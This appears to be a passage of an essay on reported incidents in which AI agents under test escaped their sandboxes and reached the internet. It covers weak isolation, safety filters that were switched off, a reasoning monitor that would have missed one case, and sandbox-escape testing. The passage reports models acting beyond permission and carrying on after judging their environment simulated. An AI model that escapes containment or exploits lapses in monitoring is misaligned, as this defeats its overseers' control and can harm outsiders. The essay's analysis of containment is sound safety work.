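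People at OpenAI were best placed to make a forecast. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes its title from the missed signals in OpenAI's report. Anyone who understood in June that agents had already been online without permission could have predicted with some confidence that it would happen again within months. The earlier incidents were near misses that people did not treat as warnings, like the hot gas damage to the Shuttle's seals.

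### Preventable mistakes

Security experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blame the test environments. Aviv Nahum of Above Security calls the incidents "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio says that when safety depends entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model."

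This is clearly true of Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

The experts' point that the mistakes were avoidable is a weaker answer to the aggregate prediction, which never assumed they were unavoidable. Most house fires are preventable too, and insurers still expect them. A forecaster who said that somebody would leave a connection open and an agent would find and use it would have been right about several organisations' systems without knowing which environment was at fault. The record of attacks on air-gapped computers is similar, since attackers relied on USB drives while people worried about radio waves.

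"Preventable" also means very different things in these incidents. Irregular could have checked whether its environments were connected. OpenAI could not have fixed a flaw it didn't know about, but it could have cut the link to the package service, which would have made it harder for the models to install the software they needed. OpenAI concluded, according to CyberScoop, that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* treats it as a sign of how hard powerful systems are to contain. I think that goes a little too far, because the environment contained a connected service and warnings had gone unheeded for weeks. Still, the OpenAI incident is the best evidence for the forecaster among all these incidents.

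IST found three conditions common to the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases: some filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some path to the internet. The companies had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later tested its usual protections and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that a separate filter for autonomous work would have blocked two of them.

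So the incidents are a poor guide to how often a released model, with its filters on, would attack outsiders. They are more useful for judging what happens before release, because companies routinely run many thousands of tests on new models with reduced safeguards.

The extra layers also depend partly on the model. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The bias that led the model to carry on would also have made the monitor fail.

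Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers to have each new model try to escape its sandbox before the real tests begin. Testers should supervise the attempt closely and ideally run it inside a second sandbox, and a model that escapes should stop and report it. If testers published how many attempts they made, how long each lasted and how many succeeded, forecasters and critics would have their first real escape rates.
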